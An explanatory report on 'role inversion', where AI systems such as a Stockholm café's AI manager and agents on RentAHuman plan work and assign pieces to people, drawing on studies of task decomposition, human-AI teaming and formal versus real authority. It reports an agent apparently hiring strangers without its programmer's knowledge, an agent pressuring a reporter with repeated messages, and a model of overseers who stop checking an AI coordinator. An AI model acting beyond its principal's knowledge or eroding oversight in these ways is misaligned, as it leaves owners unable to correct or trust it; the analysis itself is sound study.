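# When AI Systems Direct Work and People Carry Out the Pieces

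## What it means for people to become parts of an AI-run process

In role inversion, an AI system plans a job and divides it up, and people carry out parts of it. For example, Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista in Stockholm, reports to Mona, an AI system that the San Francisco company Andon Labs put in charge of a café in spring 2026. Mona wrote the job advertisement that Grzelczak answered and interviewed him by voice over Zoom. It asks the staff how much stock they have, down to the box. When a table orders no cinnamon buns, Mona asks why, and whether anyone tried to sell them some, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026).

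In most workplaces that use AI, a person decides what needs doing and hands some of it to the machine. At the café, people gave the AI, Mona, a budget and a few lines of instruction. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Mona was to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the operational details alone. Mona then arranged the electricity and internet, placed the hiring ads, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It gives the baristas their instructions over Slack, a workplace messaging service.

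Mona is bad at the job. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it had lost 93.8% of its starting 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) by June, and that the café was still making fewer than ten sales on most days in November. So a company can hand over planning to an AI system long before the system plans well, if the owner is willing to cover the losses.

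### Agents, and people as tools

Mona is an AI agent, which is a program built around a language model. An agent works towards a goal over many steps and chooses each step based on the result of the last one. A language model on its own only produces text. To do anything else, it makes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model continues from.

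An AI agent's tool is usually another program, such as a search engine or a payment system, but it can be a person. *The Human API*, a sales page for Duckbill, a company that runs errands for AI agents, gives an example. An agent sends a request with the intent "rebook_flight" and the constraint "same_day". A trained operator phones the airline, waits on hold and negotiates the change fee. The agent gets back a short result: rebooked, fee waived, 34 minutes. Duckbill advertises more than 200 such operators, at $5 per resolved request.

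That exchange can work without the agent knowing who made the call or the operator knowing why the traveller has to fly that day. The operator is a human component, the term used in the rest of these sections for a person whom the process treats as a replaceable supplier of a specified output.

### Four questions

"Planning" covers several powers that normally sit with one manager, and an AI system can hold some of them without the others. It helps to ask about each:

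- Who splits the job into tasks?
- Who assigns the tasks?
- Who judges the results?
- Who can change the plan?

An arrangement counts as role inversion when an AI system both splits up and assigns at least some of the work that people do. An AI system that does this is called an AI coordinator. The degree of inversion depends on who judges the work and who can change the plan.

At the café, Mona splits up the work, assigns it, and does most of the day-to-day judging, though Andon Labs stays involved when the stakes are high. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that at Andon Market, the company's San Francisco shop, the AI manager recommended dismissing a worker, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

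Changing the plan is the least clear-cut of the four. Grzelczak pointed out that sandwiches made in advance went bad before anyone bought them, and Mona dropped the practice. He also wanted a proper sandwich fridge, but Mona looked up the price and bought a cheaper cold plate. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes an Andon Labs account in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. The staff explained that they couldn't cook them, and when Mona suggested the high-speed oven, they explained that the eggs would probably explode. The staff can therefore change things, mostly small ones, by persuading the AI system.

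In Stockholm, Grzelczak can argue with the plans of Mona, his AI manager, but the power to overrule them belongs to Andon Labs. The company can also change how Mona manages him. When it switched the underlying model from Google's Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Mona began checking up on him far more. He could only guess at the reason, telling Nextgov/FCW, "I believe they just wanted to test" the difference.

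### Hard cases

The table applies the four questions to the café and to some arrangements where the answer is less obvious.

| Person | Who splits the job | Who assigns | Who judges | Who can change the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barista at the café | AI system | AI system | Mostly the AI system | Staff by persuasion, Andon Labs outright |
| Driver with a navigation app | App | Driver | Driver | Driver |
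| Courier under fixed dispatch rules | Company's engineers, in advance | Software | Software and customers | Company |
| Reviewer who approves an AI system's output | AI system | AI system | Reviewer | Depends on what a rejection does |
| Programmer whose own agent asks a question | Agent | Agent | Programmer | Programmer |
| Outside expert whom a stuck agent consults | Agent | Agent | Agent or its owner | Agent's owner |

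A navigation app splits a journey into turns and issues them one at a time, as commands, to a driver who may not know the whole route. This isn't role inversion, because the driver chose the destination and can ignore a turn without asking anyone, and the app will work out a new route from wherever the car is. But a delivery driver using the same app has lost most of the powers in the table if the employer's AI system picks the stops and logs every departure from the route.

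The courier's case is harder to classify. Suppose a dispatch program offers each order to the nearest free courier and suspends anyone whose customer rating drops below a threshold. This is algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers, and it doesn't require AI. Engineers decided in advance what the job consists of (collect here, deliver there), and the program applies their rules. Strictly speaking, there is no role inversion, because people made the plan.

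A courier receives an order in the same way whether a fixed rule or a language model sent it, and a suspension does the same harm. Studies of couriers and ride-hailing drivers are therefore decent evidence about what happens when software assigns and evaluates people's work. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when software splits work into tasks, since a dispatch rule never creates a new kind of task, while an AI coordinator may do so every hour.

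The reviewer in the table must approve everything before it goes out, but how much power this gives them over the AI system depends on who controls what they see and what a rejection does. If the system chooses which items they see and what information comes with each, and a rejection only sends the item back for another attempt, reviewing is one more task that the system assigns. If a rejection can stop the job or change how the system does later items, the reviewer is much closer to being a manager.

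Jon Udell, a software developer whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, dislikes the usual name for this position, "human in the loop", because "it cedes authority to the machines". He would rather describe the loop as belonging to people, who invite agents into it. That seems right as an aim, but people's authority depends on what they can do in the process, and a team can adopt Udell's wording while leaving them with the same reject button.

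The last hard case is a programmer whose coding agent stops halfway through a job to ask which of two databases to use. This has the form of a tool call to a person. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework built on such calls. Its agent breaks a task into smaller and smaller subtasks and decides whether a person or the AI should do each one. It calls on the person for an ability it lacks, for information it can't access, such as a private preference, or for a decision that needs someone's authority.

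Tang and colleagues had 32 participants work once with an agent that led the task and once with an ordinary chat assistant that the participant led. Half planned trips and half outlined stories. They report better results and a lighter workload when the agent led, but the sessions lasted 15 minutes and used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

They also insist that "tool" describes a way of coordinating and takes no authority away from anyone. That is believable for their participants, because someone planning a trip knows what it is for and can throw out the itinerary. The programmer is in the same position. Answering the AI is role inversion by the definition above, but of the shallowest kind, and it ends when the programmer has answered.

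An agent can also put the same question to a stranger. Y Combinator's *Humwork* describes a start-up that connects stuck agents, including coding agents, to a human expert in under 30 seconds. The expert may get exactly the words that the programmer would have got, but didn't choose the project, may never learn what it was for, and has no say in what the agent does with the answer. The assurance that Tang and colleagues give doesn't automatically apply to this person. It depends on whether the person asked also owns the job, which the request itself doesn't show.

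### Older versions of the idea

Working to someone else's plan is not new. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor built a system around it, which he set out in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911, reprinted 1919). Managers planned each man's work at least a day ahead and, in most cases, gave him complete written instructions. The book describes labourers who each took two slips of paper from a numbered pigeonhole every morning. One slip told the man which implements to fetch and where to start, and the other gave his record for the day before. Many of the men couldn't read, but they all knew that a yellow slip meant they had fallen short of their full task.

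The slips served much the same purpose as Mona's Slack messages. In Taylor's yard, the answer to each of the four questions is the management, so the position of the person at the bottom is more than a century old. Role inversion takes the planning that Taylor moved from workers to managers and gives it to an AI system.

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who became one of the founders of interactive computing, described a version of that move in 1960. His paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis* distinguishes two kinds of system. In "mechanically extended man", the human operator supplies the initiative and the direction, and the machine extends an arm or an eye. In "humanly extended machines", automation has replaced most of the people, and "the men who remain are there more to help than to be helped". They mainly do what the engineers couldn't automate.

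Licklider had large military and industrial control systems in mind, but the description fits Duckbill's operators well enough. *Meta Muse is People* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that contractors quietly handled some of the phone calls users had asked Meta's AI agent Muse to make. The description also fits those contractors, and many of the errands on RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks in the physical world. RentAHuman lists more than 787,000 profiles by its own count.

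Licklider hoped instead for a close partnership in which people would set the goals, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work in between. But he qualified this by saying that people would set the goals "of course, at least in the early years".

Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, let software post small tasks, such as labelling a photograph or transcribing a receipt, and collect people's answers much as it would collect data from another program. The customer was still a person, who designed the tasks beforehand, set the price and decided which answers to accept. Tang and colleagues distinguish their work from these earlier systems, which typically ran on a fixed task structure or an outside controller. In their work, an AI agent decides during a job which tasks to create and whether to give one to a person.

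### Two bodies of thought

Whether this is a problem depends partly on how people and technology fit together at work, and partly on what happens when the change spreads across a society. Sociotechnical research, which began with a 1951 study of British coal mines, treats a workplace's people, relationships, tools and procedures as one system. IEEE's *Sociotechnical systems* explains the field's main principle, joint optimization, as designing the social and technical sides together instead of choosing the technology first and fitting the workers around it.

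Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. Role inversion doesn't fit this argument neatly, because people are still doing the work and only the planning has moved to AI.

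## How an AI system divides a job and hands pieces to people

An AI coordinator has to spell out the planning that managers often do partly in their heads. It breaks a goal into tasks, gives each task to a program or a person, sends out requests and fits the answers back into the plan. For example, a landlord whose tenant has moved out of a flat might tell an AI coordinator to have the flat inspected and let again within three weeks, spending at most £600 on repairs.

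### From a goal to a graph of tasks

The coordinator starts by listing the tasks and noting which must wait for others. Computer scientists call this decomposition and the result a task graph. Each task is a point, and an arrow between two points means one task can't start until the other ends. For the flat, the coordinator might list eight tasks.

| Task | Waits for | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
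| 1. Read the lease and the move-in inventory, and list what to check | Nothing | AI coordinator |
| 2. Photograph every room and test the taps, heating and smoke alarms | 1 | Photographer |
| 3. Compare the photographs with the inventory, list repairs and propose deductions from the old tenant's deposit | 2 | AI coordinator |
| 4. Do the repairs | 3 | Repairer |
| 5. Set the rent and write the advertisement | 2 | AI coordinator |
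| 6. Answer enquiries and book viewings | 5 | AI coordinator |
| 7. Show applicants round | 4 and 6 | Viewing host |
| 8. Rank the applicants and draft a tenancy agreement | 7 | AI coordinator |

Tasks 3 and 5 need only the photographs, so they can run at the same time. The viewings need a repaired flat and some applicants.

The graph can change while the job is running. If the photographs show a broken lock, the coordinator can add a locksmith's visit and make the viewings wait for it. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, called a Manager Agent. It can add, remove, split and assign tasks, change which tasks must wait for others, inspect the work so far and message workers.

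They regard dividing the job into tasks as the bottleneck because every later step relies on it. If the coordinator doesn't schedule viewings after repairs, applicants will see a kitchen without a working tap, even if everyone does their own task properly.

### Choosing who does what

The coordinator can't hold a camera, mend a tap or open a door, so three of the eight tasks go to people. The Human Tool framework, which Tang and colleagues built for agents that call on people, describes each person to the agent under three headings:

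- **Capabilities** are what the person can do that AI finds difficult, such as making a hard judgement, having an original idea or acting in the physical world.
- **Information** is what the person knows and the agent doesn't, including expertise, private facts and preferences.
- **Authority** covers which decisions need the person's approval and what the agent may know about them.

Each heading is also a reason to involve someone. In the flat example, the agent needs the photographer, the repairer and the host for their capabilities, and the owner for the authority to sign the tenancy agreement, which is still unsigned. The agent's instructions require it to label every task as its own or the person's, and to keep an agenda of what is finished, under way and waiting for the person.

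Either a person or an AI could do some tasks. A person could write the advertisement for the flat, for example, and might enjoy it. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people and 21 language models to act as managers and make choices like this. For each task, the manager saw how accurate a human worker and an AI worker would be, and how much the human would enjoy the task compared with the alternative.

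People needed about 35 points of enjoyment to offset a 10-point gap in accuracy when the description left out the stakes, and about 61 points when it said the stakes were high. The stakes affected the models' choices much more than people's. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did, but at high stakes, 11 of them in effect chose by accuracy alone. So a company could unintentionally change who gets the pleasant work by switching its coordinator to a different model or describing more of its projects as important.

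In these hypothetical choices, the models were given a figure for enjoyment, but a working coordinator may not have one. The worker records that Masters and colleagues describe hold skills, current assignments, availability and cost. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) more broadly criticizes current practice in ride-hailing and logistics for delegating to people without considering their welfare. As a partial remedy, Masters and colleagues propose writing fairness into the coordinator's objective so that it doesn't keep giving one group the dull tasks.

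### The request and the answer

A coordinator gives a task to another AI model by filling in a form. *DecisionBench* (2026), a test of how well models delegate to one another, uses a form with three fields: the receiving model's name, a description of the subtask and a spending limit. The receiving model gets only the description and its own standing instructions.

Requests to people can look much the same. A posting on RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents hire people, has fields for a title, a description, the skills needed, the place, the price and the number of workers wanted. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) point out in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* that workers see the description of the task but not the aim behind it, which leaves them with only a fragment of the plan.

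A fixed format doesn't have to hide the purpose. In the Human Tool framework, the agent begins by telling the person what the goal is and how the two of them will work together. It also has to allow for ways in which people differ from programs: they can be slow, misunderstand, negotiate or refuse. But telling people more takes extra effort, and a coordinator that wants only a set of photographs can get them without explaining anything. The three people who work on the flat might see this much:

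| Person | Can see | Can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Photographer | Address, door code, list of rooms and fittings, deadline, fee | The move-in inventory, or that the photographs will affect how much of the deposit the old tenant gets back |
| Repairer | Pictures of a dripping tap and a cracked tile, price limit, deadline | The other photographs, including one of a stained bedroom ceiling, or the reason for the deadline |
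| Viewing host | Visitors' names and times, answers to likely questions, a short form about each visitor | The repair record, or that the form will affect who gets the flat |

None of the three people knows who the other two are. When one sends back an answer, the coordinator checks it, marks the task as finished and releases any tasks that depended on it.

The information people send back depends on what the coordinator requested. Suppose the photographer notices a smell of damp in the bedroom. The form has fields for pictures and for a pass or fail on each fitting, so the photographer doesn't report the smell, and the coordinator takes the stain on the ceiling for old paint. The repairer would probably have suspected a leak, but has no reason to go into the bedroom, and the host can't explain the smell to a visitor who asks about it. A comments box would help if the coordinator acted on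 what people wrote in it.

The coordinator also needs a way to confirm that the work was done, since it can't go and look. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks that were publicly visible on 31 May 2026, nearly all of them on RentAHuman. About 37% called for a photograph and 31% for something that identified the worker. Another 19% called for work, evidence or availability on several separate occasions. These figures don't separate proof from the task itself, and for the flat's photographer the pictures would be both.

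### An experiment with people as tools

In Tang and colleagues' experiment, 32 people planned trips or outlined stories, once with the agent in charge and once in charge themselves. Half had the agent in charge first. One trip took four people from Las Vegas to Santa Maria for three days on a budget of $3,700.

| Measure | Participant led | Agent led |
|---|---|---|
| Trip plans, percent correct | 72.7 | 86.7 |
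| Story outlines, score from a language model | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| Story outlines, average win rate with human judges | 37% | 61% |
| Mental effort reported by story writers | 87.9 | 70.6 |

Trip planners also reported less effort when the agent led, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. One said the agent "did the dirty work".

These are large gains for 15-minute sessions, but they come from only 16 people per task and an old model, and the paper reports only statistically significant results. Besides calling on people, the agent had instructions to draw up a detailed plan, ask probing questions, encourage the participant and use the occasional emoji. Participants credited the clear steps for the improvement, and an assistant that suggested clear steps while leaving them in charge might have done as well. The experiment also didn't test the AI working alone, so it can't show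 that the people improved the results.

The design only partly supports Tang and colleagues' assurance that people lose no authority by being a "tool". The day before the experiment, participants answered eight multiple-choice questions, two of which were about authority: how they would divide decisions with an AI, and how much personal information they would share. The system turned the answers into a profile for the agent. The published example is a traveller called Alice, who leaves most things to the AI "but makes major decisions independently".

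The agent then has to work out which decisions Alice would consider major, and it chooses when to consult her and what to show her. In the story sessions, the agent kept "end-to-end control" of the story's structure and progress. It had instructions to get the participant's final approval, which is a real safeguard, but by then it had shaped most of what they were approving. Some participants said they felt "carried along", and Tang and colleagues suggest adding a few checkpoints for future users.

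So participants kept the right to decide, but some of their effective control over what gets decided passed to the agent. That may suit someone who wants a holiday planned. A hired worker in the same position wouldn't have final approval, because that would belong to the client.

### How well AI systems manage

An experiment with one person at a time leaves out most of what makes management hard. Masters and colleagues try to capture the rest in a formal model called a partially observable stochastic game. "Game" means that several decision-makers act, each with its own aims. "Stochastic" means that chance affects what happens, and "partially observable" that nobody sees everything. They write the model as

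⟨I, S, b⁰, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ}⟩

where:

- I is the set of decision-makers, made up of the manager and the workers.
- S is the set of states the job could be in, and b⁰ gives the probability of each starting state.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to decision-maker i, and Oᵢ is the set of things it could observe.
- P gives the probability of each next state, and of what everyone observes, once all of them have acted.
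- Rᵢ is the reward that decision-maker i gets.

A state is a list of five things, ⟨G, W, C, X, U⟩. For the flat, G is the graph of eight tasks, W is the list of available workers, C is all the messages so far, X is everything the work has produced, such as the photographs, and U is how much the owner cares about speed, cost and quality. The manager sees the graph but may have to guess at U. A worker may see only their own tasks and messages and the files they made, so the photographer's narrow view of the flat is normal in this model.

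The manager's reward reflects the owner's preferences and includes penalties for breaking rules, while a worker's reward may depend only on finishing their own tasks. If the manager has a rough model of how workers behave, its best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward given that behaviour. But people learn and adapt, which makes the problem harder, so Masters and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. They prefer equilibria that are also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off.

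None of this explains how a manager can find such a policy. To test current systems, Masters and colleagues built a simulator with 20 jobs, including a marketing campaign, an airline launch and a university accreditation. They put OpenAI's GPT-5 in charge of simulated workers, some of which stood in for humans, and ran each job five times. One version of the manager took randomly selected actions and chose only their details. Another reasoned about what to do at every step. The third read the plan, assigned every task at the start and then left the workers alone.

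| Manager | Goal completion | Keeping to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Reasoning at each step | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Everything assigned at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

The AI manager that handed out all the work at once and did no further managing got the most done. It was also quicker in 16 of the 20 jobs than the manager that reasoned at each step, which took an average of 46.9 simulated hours, largely because tasks piled up behind simulated people who hadn't finished theirs. But handing out everything at once led to worse compliance with the rules, which mattered most in jobs with many documents and audits.

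GPT-5 is no longer a recent model, and newer ones may well score higher. GPT-5 itself planned far more actively than its predecessor, GPT-4.1, splitting tasks 14 times as often. The simulated workers are a bigger limitation, because they can't get annoyed, cut corners or tell the owner that the plan makes no sense. The Stockholm café managed by the AI system Mona, which runs on a newer model and directs real staff, is still losing money.

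Masters and colleagues also worry about who takes the blame. If the photographs of the flat miss a damaged wall, the photographer will look responsible, even if the coordinator left that wall off the list. A log of the coordinator's actions could show who was at fault, provided the photographer can see it.

### The case for letting AI coordinate

The efficiency argument for putting AI systems in charge, even though they are uneven managers, starts from evidence that people are often bad at working with AI when they are in control. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. A g of 0.5 is a medium-sized difference.

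People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that this second result depended on which one was better. When the person was better, the pair outperformed both the person and the AI alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

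Tang and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is that when people and AI work together, the person usually has to coordinate and check everything, including work the AI does better. They propose letting the AI coordinate and ask for help where a person has something to add.

An earlier experiment supports them on one point. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022), people and an AI system classified images. The two together beat the AI alone when the AI passed images to people, but not when people passed images to the AI. People were willing to delegate, but they couldn't tell which images they were likely to get wrong, so they handed over the wrong ones. The project page, *Collaboration and delegation between humans and artificial intelligence*, calls the successful arrangement "inversion" and adds that people could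 have done better than inversion if they had delegated well.

That is good evidence for letting an AI system pass on single items when it is unsure. It is much less relevant to the flat, because image classification comes with the tasks already separated. For the flat, the coordinator has to invent the tasks, put them in order and notice when one is missing.

Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis also used older kinds of AI that don't generate text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. It found a similar pattern across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner working alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone. Results were better when people and AI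 did different parts of the task. The researchers treat this as a finding to investigate further, because the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) describes one case in which an agent failed a data analysis because it couldn't navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, the agent finished correctly, and 68.7% faster than a person working alone. But researchers chose how to split the job. An AI coordinator would have had to detect that it was stuck on the folders and infer that a person could navigate them.

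People might also get better at working with AI if they had the chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most of the studies lacked features that would help people learn, such as feedback on whether they had been right. Studies that gave this feedback had somewhat better results. So the case for dividing work between people and AI is fairly good, but the case for having the AI do the dividing is much weaker. Part of the performance gap that AI-led division would close may exist because people never learned how reliable their AI was.

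### RentAHuman

Companies have gone ahead without this evidence. RentAHuman describes its service as a sequence of prompt, match, proof and payment. A client or its AI agent sets a task, specifies the proof it wants, then picks a worker. The platform holds the money until the client approves the proof. Co-founder Alexander Liteplo describes the aim as "turning humans into API's endpoints". An endpoint is an address where a program receives requests from other programs. According to Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, the company has a team of three and has worked on trials including a laundromat with an AI manager.

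Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 postings that were publicly visible on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the site opened. They used the account numbers to tell how each one had arrived. Of these, 204 came through the website, and the other 99, or 32.7%, came through channels meant for software. People can use those channels too, so AI agents may not have written all 99. An agent can also operate the website like a person, and its postings would then be counted among the 204.

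Some of the 99 do look like the work of agents. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart. Another, with the display name "Cursor Agent", posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a code editor. If that is right, an agent was splitting up a project and offering parts of it to strangers, perhaps without the programmer knowing. A third asked for someone to deliver a specific item to a specific person in Barcelona at an exact time.

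Workers would have had trouble telling any of this from the site, which labelled 300 of the 303 postings as coming from a human, including every one that arrived through the software channels. The labelling matters because no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person who can hire anyone, as JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes. Mehta and Deshkumar also found postings recruiting workers for fraud and other abuse.

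Very little work seems to have been done. The postings drew almost 30,000 applications, but workers had filled only 0.8% of the places on offer. Only 37 postings were marked "completed", and 35 of those listed no workers. Clients can close a posting at any time, so "completed" may mean only that someone closed it.

By the end of May the site had more postings, and YeckehZaare found that 72 of the 779 tasks named an agent or bot as the client. Three-quarters of the 72 required someone to act in the physical world, compared with 45% of those with a human label, as one would expect if agents hire people mainly for physical work. But the 72 came from only 20 account names, and nobody had checked the labels. Clients had cancelled 404 of the 779 tasks by then. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions against generalising from the early measurement until researchers have repeated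 it on other platforms and at other times.

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, tried the site as a worker. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that he offered himself at $5 an hour, but no agents contacted him, so he began applying for tasks. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to take flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic on behalf of a start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him. After two days he had earned nothing.

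## Who holds authority when the AI gives the instructions

An AI agent on RentAHuman has no legal right to hire anyone, but it can write the task, pick the worker and decide whether the worker's photographs are good enough. Its owner has the right to do all of this but may never look at the posting. The owner keeps formal authority, the recognised right to decide, while the agent has gained real authority, which is effective control over what is decided.

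*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses these terms to describe ordinary companies. Shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, the top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often approve whatever the company's divisions propose. Those higher up keep their formal rights but go along with the people below them, because those people know more and want roughly the same things, so overruling them could easily make matters worse.

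Gilman (2025) wrote about managers who ask a chatbot whether they should fire someone. The manager still makes the decision, but the chatbot may have real authority, depending on how much the manager knows about the employee and whether they would ever go against its answer.

### A model of an overseer and an adviser

Aghion and Tirole's model has a superior, who can always overrule, and a subordinate, who looks for projects to propose. Take the flat from the previous section, and suppose that its owner has to approve each repair that the AI coordinator recommends. The model then needs three numbers:

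- **E** is the probability that the owner finds out which repair would suit her best.
- **e** is the probability that the coordinator finds out enough to recommend a repair.
- **a** is the probability that the repair the coordinator prefers is also the best one for the owner.

If the owner is informed, she picks the best repair, whatever the coordinator recommends. If only the coordinator is informed, she approves its recommendation. If neither is, nothing happens, because a repair picked at random could be a disaster. Let the best repair be worth 1 to her and any other repair that the coordinator might recommend be worth 0. Then:

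AI's share of decisions = (1 − E)e

Owner's gain = E + (1 − E)ea

This is her gross gain, before subtracting the cost of the time she spends checking.

Suppose a is 0.9. At first the owner looks into repairs carefully (E = 0.6) and the coordinator isn't very good (e = 0.5). The coordinator decides 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 of the repairs, and the owner's gain is 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.78. Then the coordinator improves to e = 0.95, and the owner cuts back her checking to E = 0.1. The coordinator now decides 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 of the repairs, and the owner has more free time and a higher gain of 0.1 + 0.855 × 0.9, or about 0.87.

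The table shows the two changes separately. Its last column shows her gain if *a* fell to 0.5, perhaps because the company behind the coordinator started taking commission from a chain of repairers.

| Situation | E | e | AI's share of decisions | Owner's gain if a = 0.9 | Owner's gain if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| The coordinator improves | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
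| The owner checks less | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.87 | 0.53 |

### Why the owner keeps agreeing

Both changes are reasonable at the time. In this model, the owner gives up nothing to get the better coordinator. Checking less lowers her gross gain by about 0.07 but saves most of the time she spent checking.

Checking also becomes much less valuable once the coordinator improves. It only helps when the coordinator would have found nothing or recommended the wrong repair, so each unit increase in E is worth 1 − ea, which falls from 0.55 to 0.145. If the marginal cost of checking rises in proportion to E, an owner who previously chose E = 0.6 would now choose about 0.16.

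But a change in a now affects her much more. For each fall of 0.1 in a, she loses a tenth of the AI's share of decisions, which is 0.02 at the start and almost 0.09 at the end. If a had fallen to 0.5 at the start, she would have lost 0.08. Now she would lose 0.34 and be left with about 0.53, well below the 0.78 she had with the worse coordinator.

If she knew that a had fallen, she would go back to checking, which would be worth about as much as it was at the start. But she would have trouble finding out, because she can compare her own choice with the coordinator's only when both are informed, which now happens in fewer than 10 repairs out of 100. Among those she would see about five disagreements where she used to see one. A landlord with a thousand repairs a year would probably notice this, but the owner of one flat wouldn't. She may also have forgotten how to judge a repair, which the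 model doesn't include.

The owner of the flat at least chose how closely to look. An employee who approves a coordinator's decisions all day may not have that choice. Aghion and Tirole show that superiors approve more decisions without checking them when they have many subordinates or must decide quickly. They mention company directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives, when they usually have to accept it. An AI coordinator can produce decisions faster than anyone can read them, so it can overload and hurry its overseer even if no one planned it.

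De Stefano (2025), a labour lawyer, describes a paradox in which algorithmic systems strengthen an employer's powers over its workers, yet leave both managers and workers "simultaneously augmented and disempowered". The company can direct people more closely, while its managers decide less.

### What the model leaves out

In the version used here, a recommended repair may fail to help but can't make things worse. A real coordinator could recommend a repair that floods the flat below, in which case a gain of 0.53 would be optimistic.

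Aghion and Tirole consider a harmful option in a footnote. An uninformed superior can still refuse to approve anything until the subordinate proves that the proposal isn't the harmful one. For example, an owner who knows nothing about plumbing can insist on seeing a plumber's certificate. Refusing works only if the superior can verify the proof, but it's useful, and checking the proof probably takes much less time than working out which repair is best.

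The model also treats *a* as fixed and known, though Aghion and Tirole note that a superior might raise it by recruiting and training people carefully or by making rules about what they can do. The user of an AI system may control only the rules. Replacing the underlying AI model, as Andon Labs did at the Stockholm café, can also change *a* suddenly.

The model may overstate the case for leaving AI managers alone. Its main argument against close supervision is that people who expect to be overruled stop looking for good ideas. This may not apply to an AI system, which will search for repairs when told to, whether or not it expects to be overruled. If it doesn't apply, checking an AI coordinator takes the overseer's time but doesn't discourage the coordinator, so the case for close supervision is stronger than for a human subordinate.

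Finally, the model has only two parties, and neither of them is the repairer.

### Authority that the worker accepts

In *The Functions of the Executive* (1938), Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, argued that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. To accept it, the person has to understand the order, believe that it fits the organisation's purpose, find it compatible with their own interests and be able to carry it out. Barnard thought that most orders fall into a "zone of indifference", where people comply without much thought.

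In a 1951 passage that Aghion and Tirole quote, the economist Herbert Simon wrote that a boss exercises authority over a worker when the worker lets the boss choose what the worker does. The worker usually allows this only for a limited set of actions, which Simon called the "area of acceptance". For example, a barista's area of acceptance might include wiping tables but not lending the café money.

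On this account, the boss doesn't have to be human. If Grzelczak, the Stockholm barista, follows Mona's instructions much as he would follow another manager's, then Mona has authority over him for as long as he does. It also follows that workers have some power that doesn't depend on the law. The coordinator in the flat example can't open the front door, so viewings can't happen unless someone agrees to open it.

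The extent of this power depends on the worker's situation. Someone who badly needs the fee will accept a wider range of orders. Someone who sees only a fragment of the job can't tell whether it serves a purpose they would support. The photographer agreed to photograph a flat, but might have felt differently about helping the owner keep a former tenant's deposit. A worker in that position can meet Barnard's condition about purpose only by trusting whoever sent the request.

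### Who takes the blame

A person can have formal authority without real authority and still be held responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the companies behind it.

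One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, for which the operators took much of the blame. A light on their control panel had gone out, which they took to mean that a valve had closed. It meant only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, and the valve was stuck open.

Suppose an employee approves repairs for a letting agency with E = 0.1. The employee's name is on every approval, including the 85.5% of repairs that the coordinator in effect decided. When one of these repairs floods the flat below, it is fair to blame the employee if they had time to check it and chose not to. But if the agency gave them 400 approvals a day, most of the blame belongs to the agency. The approval looks the same in both cases, so an investigator needs to know how much time and information the employee had.

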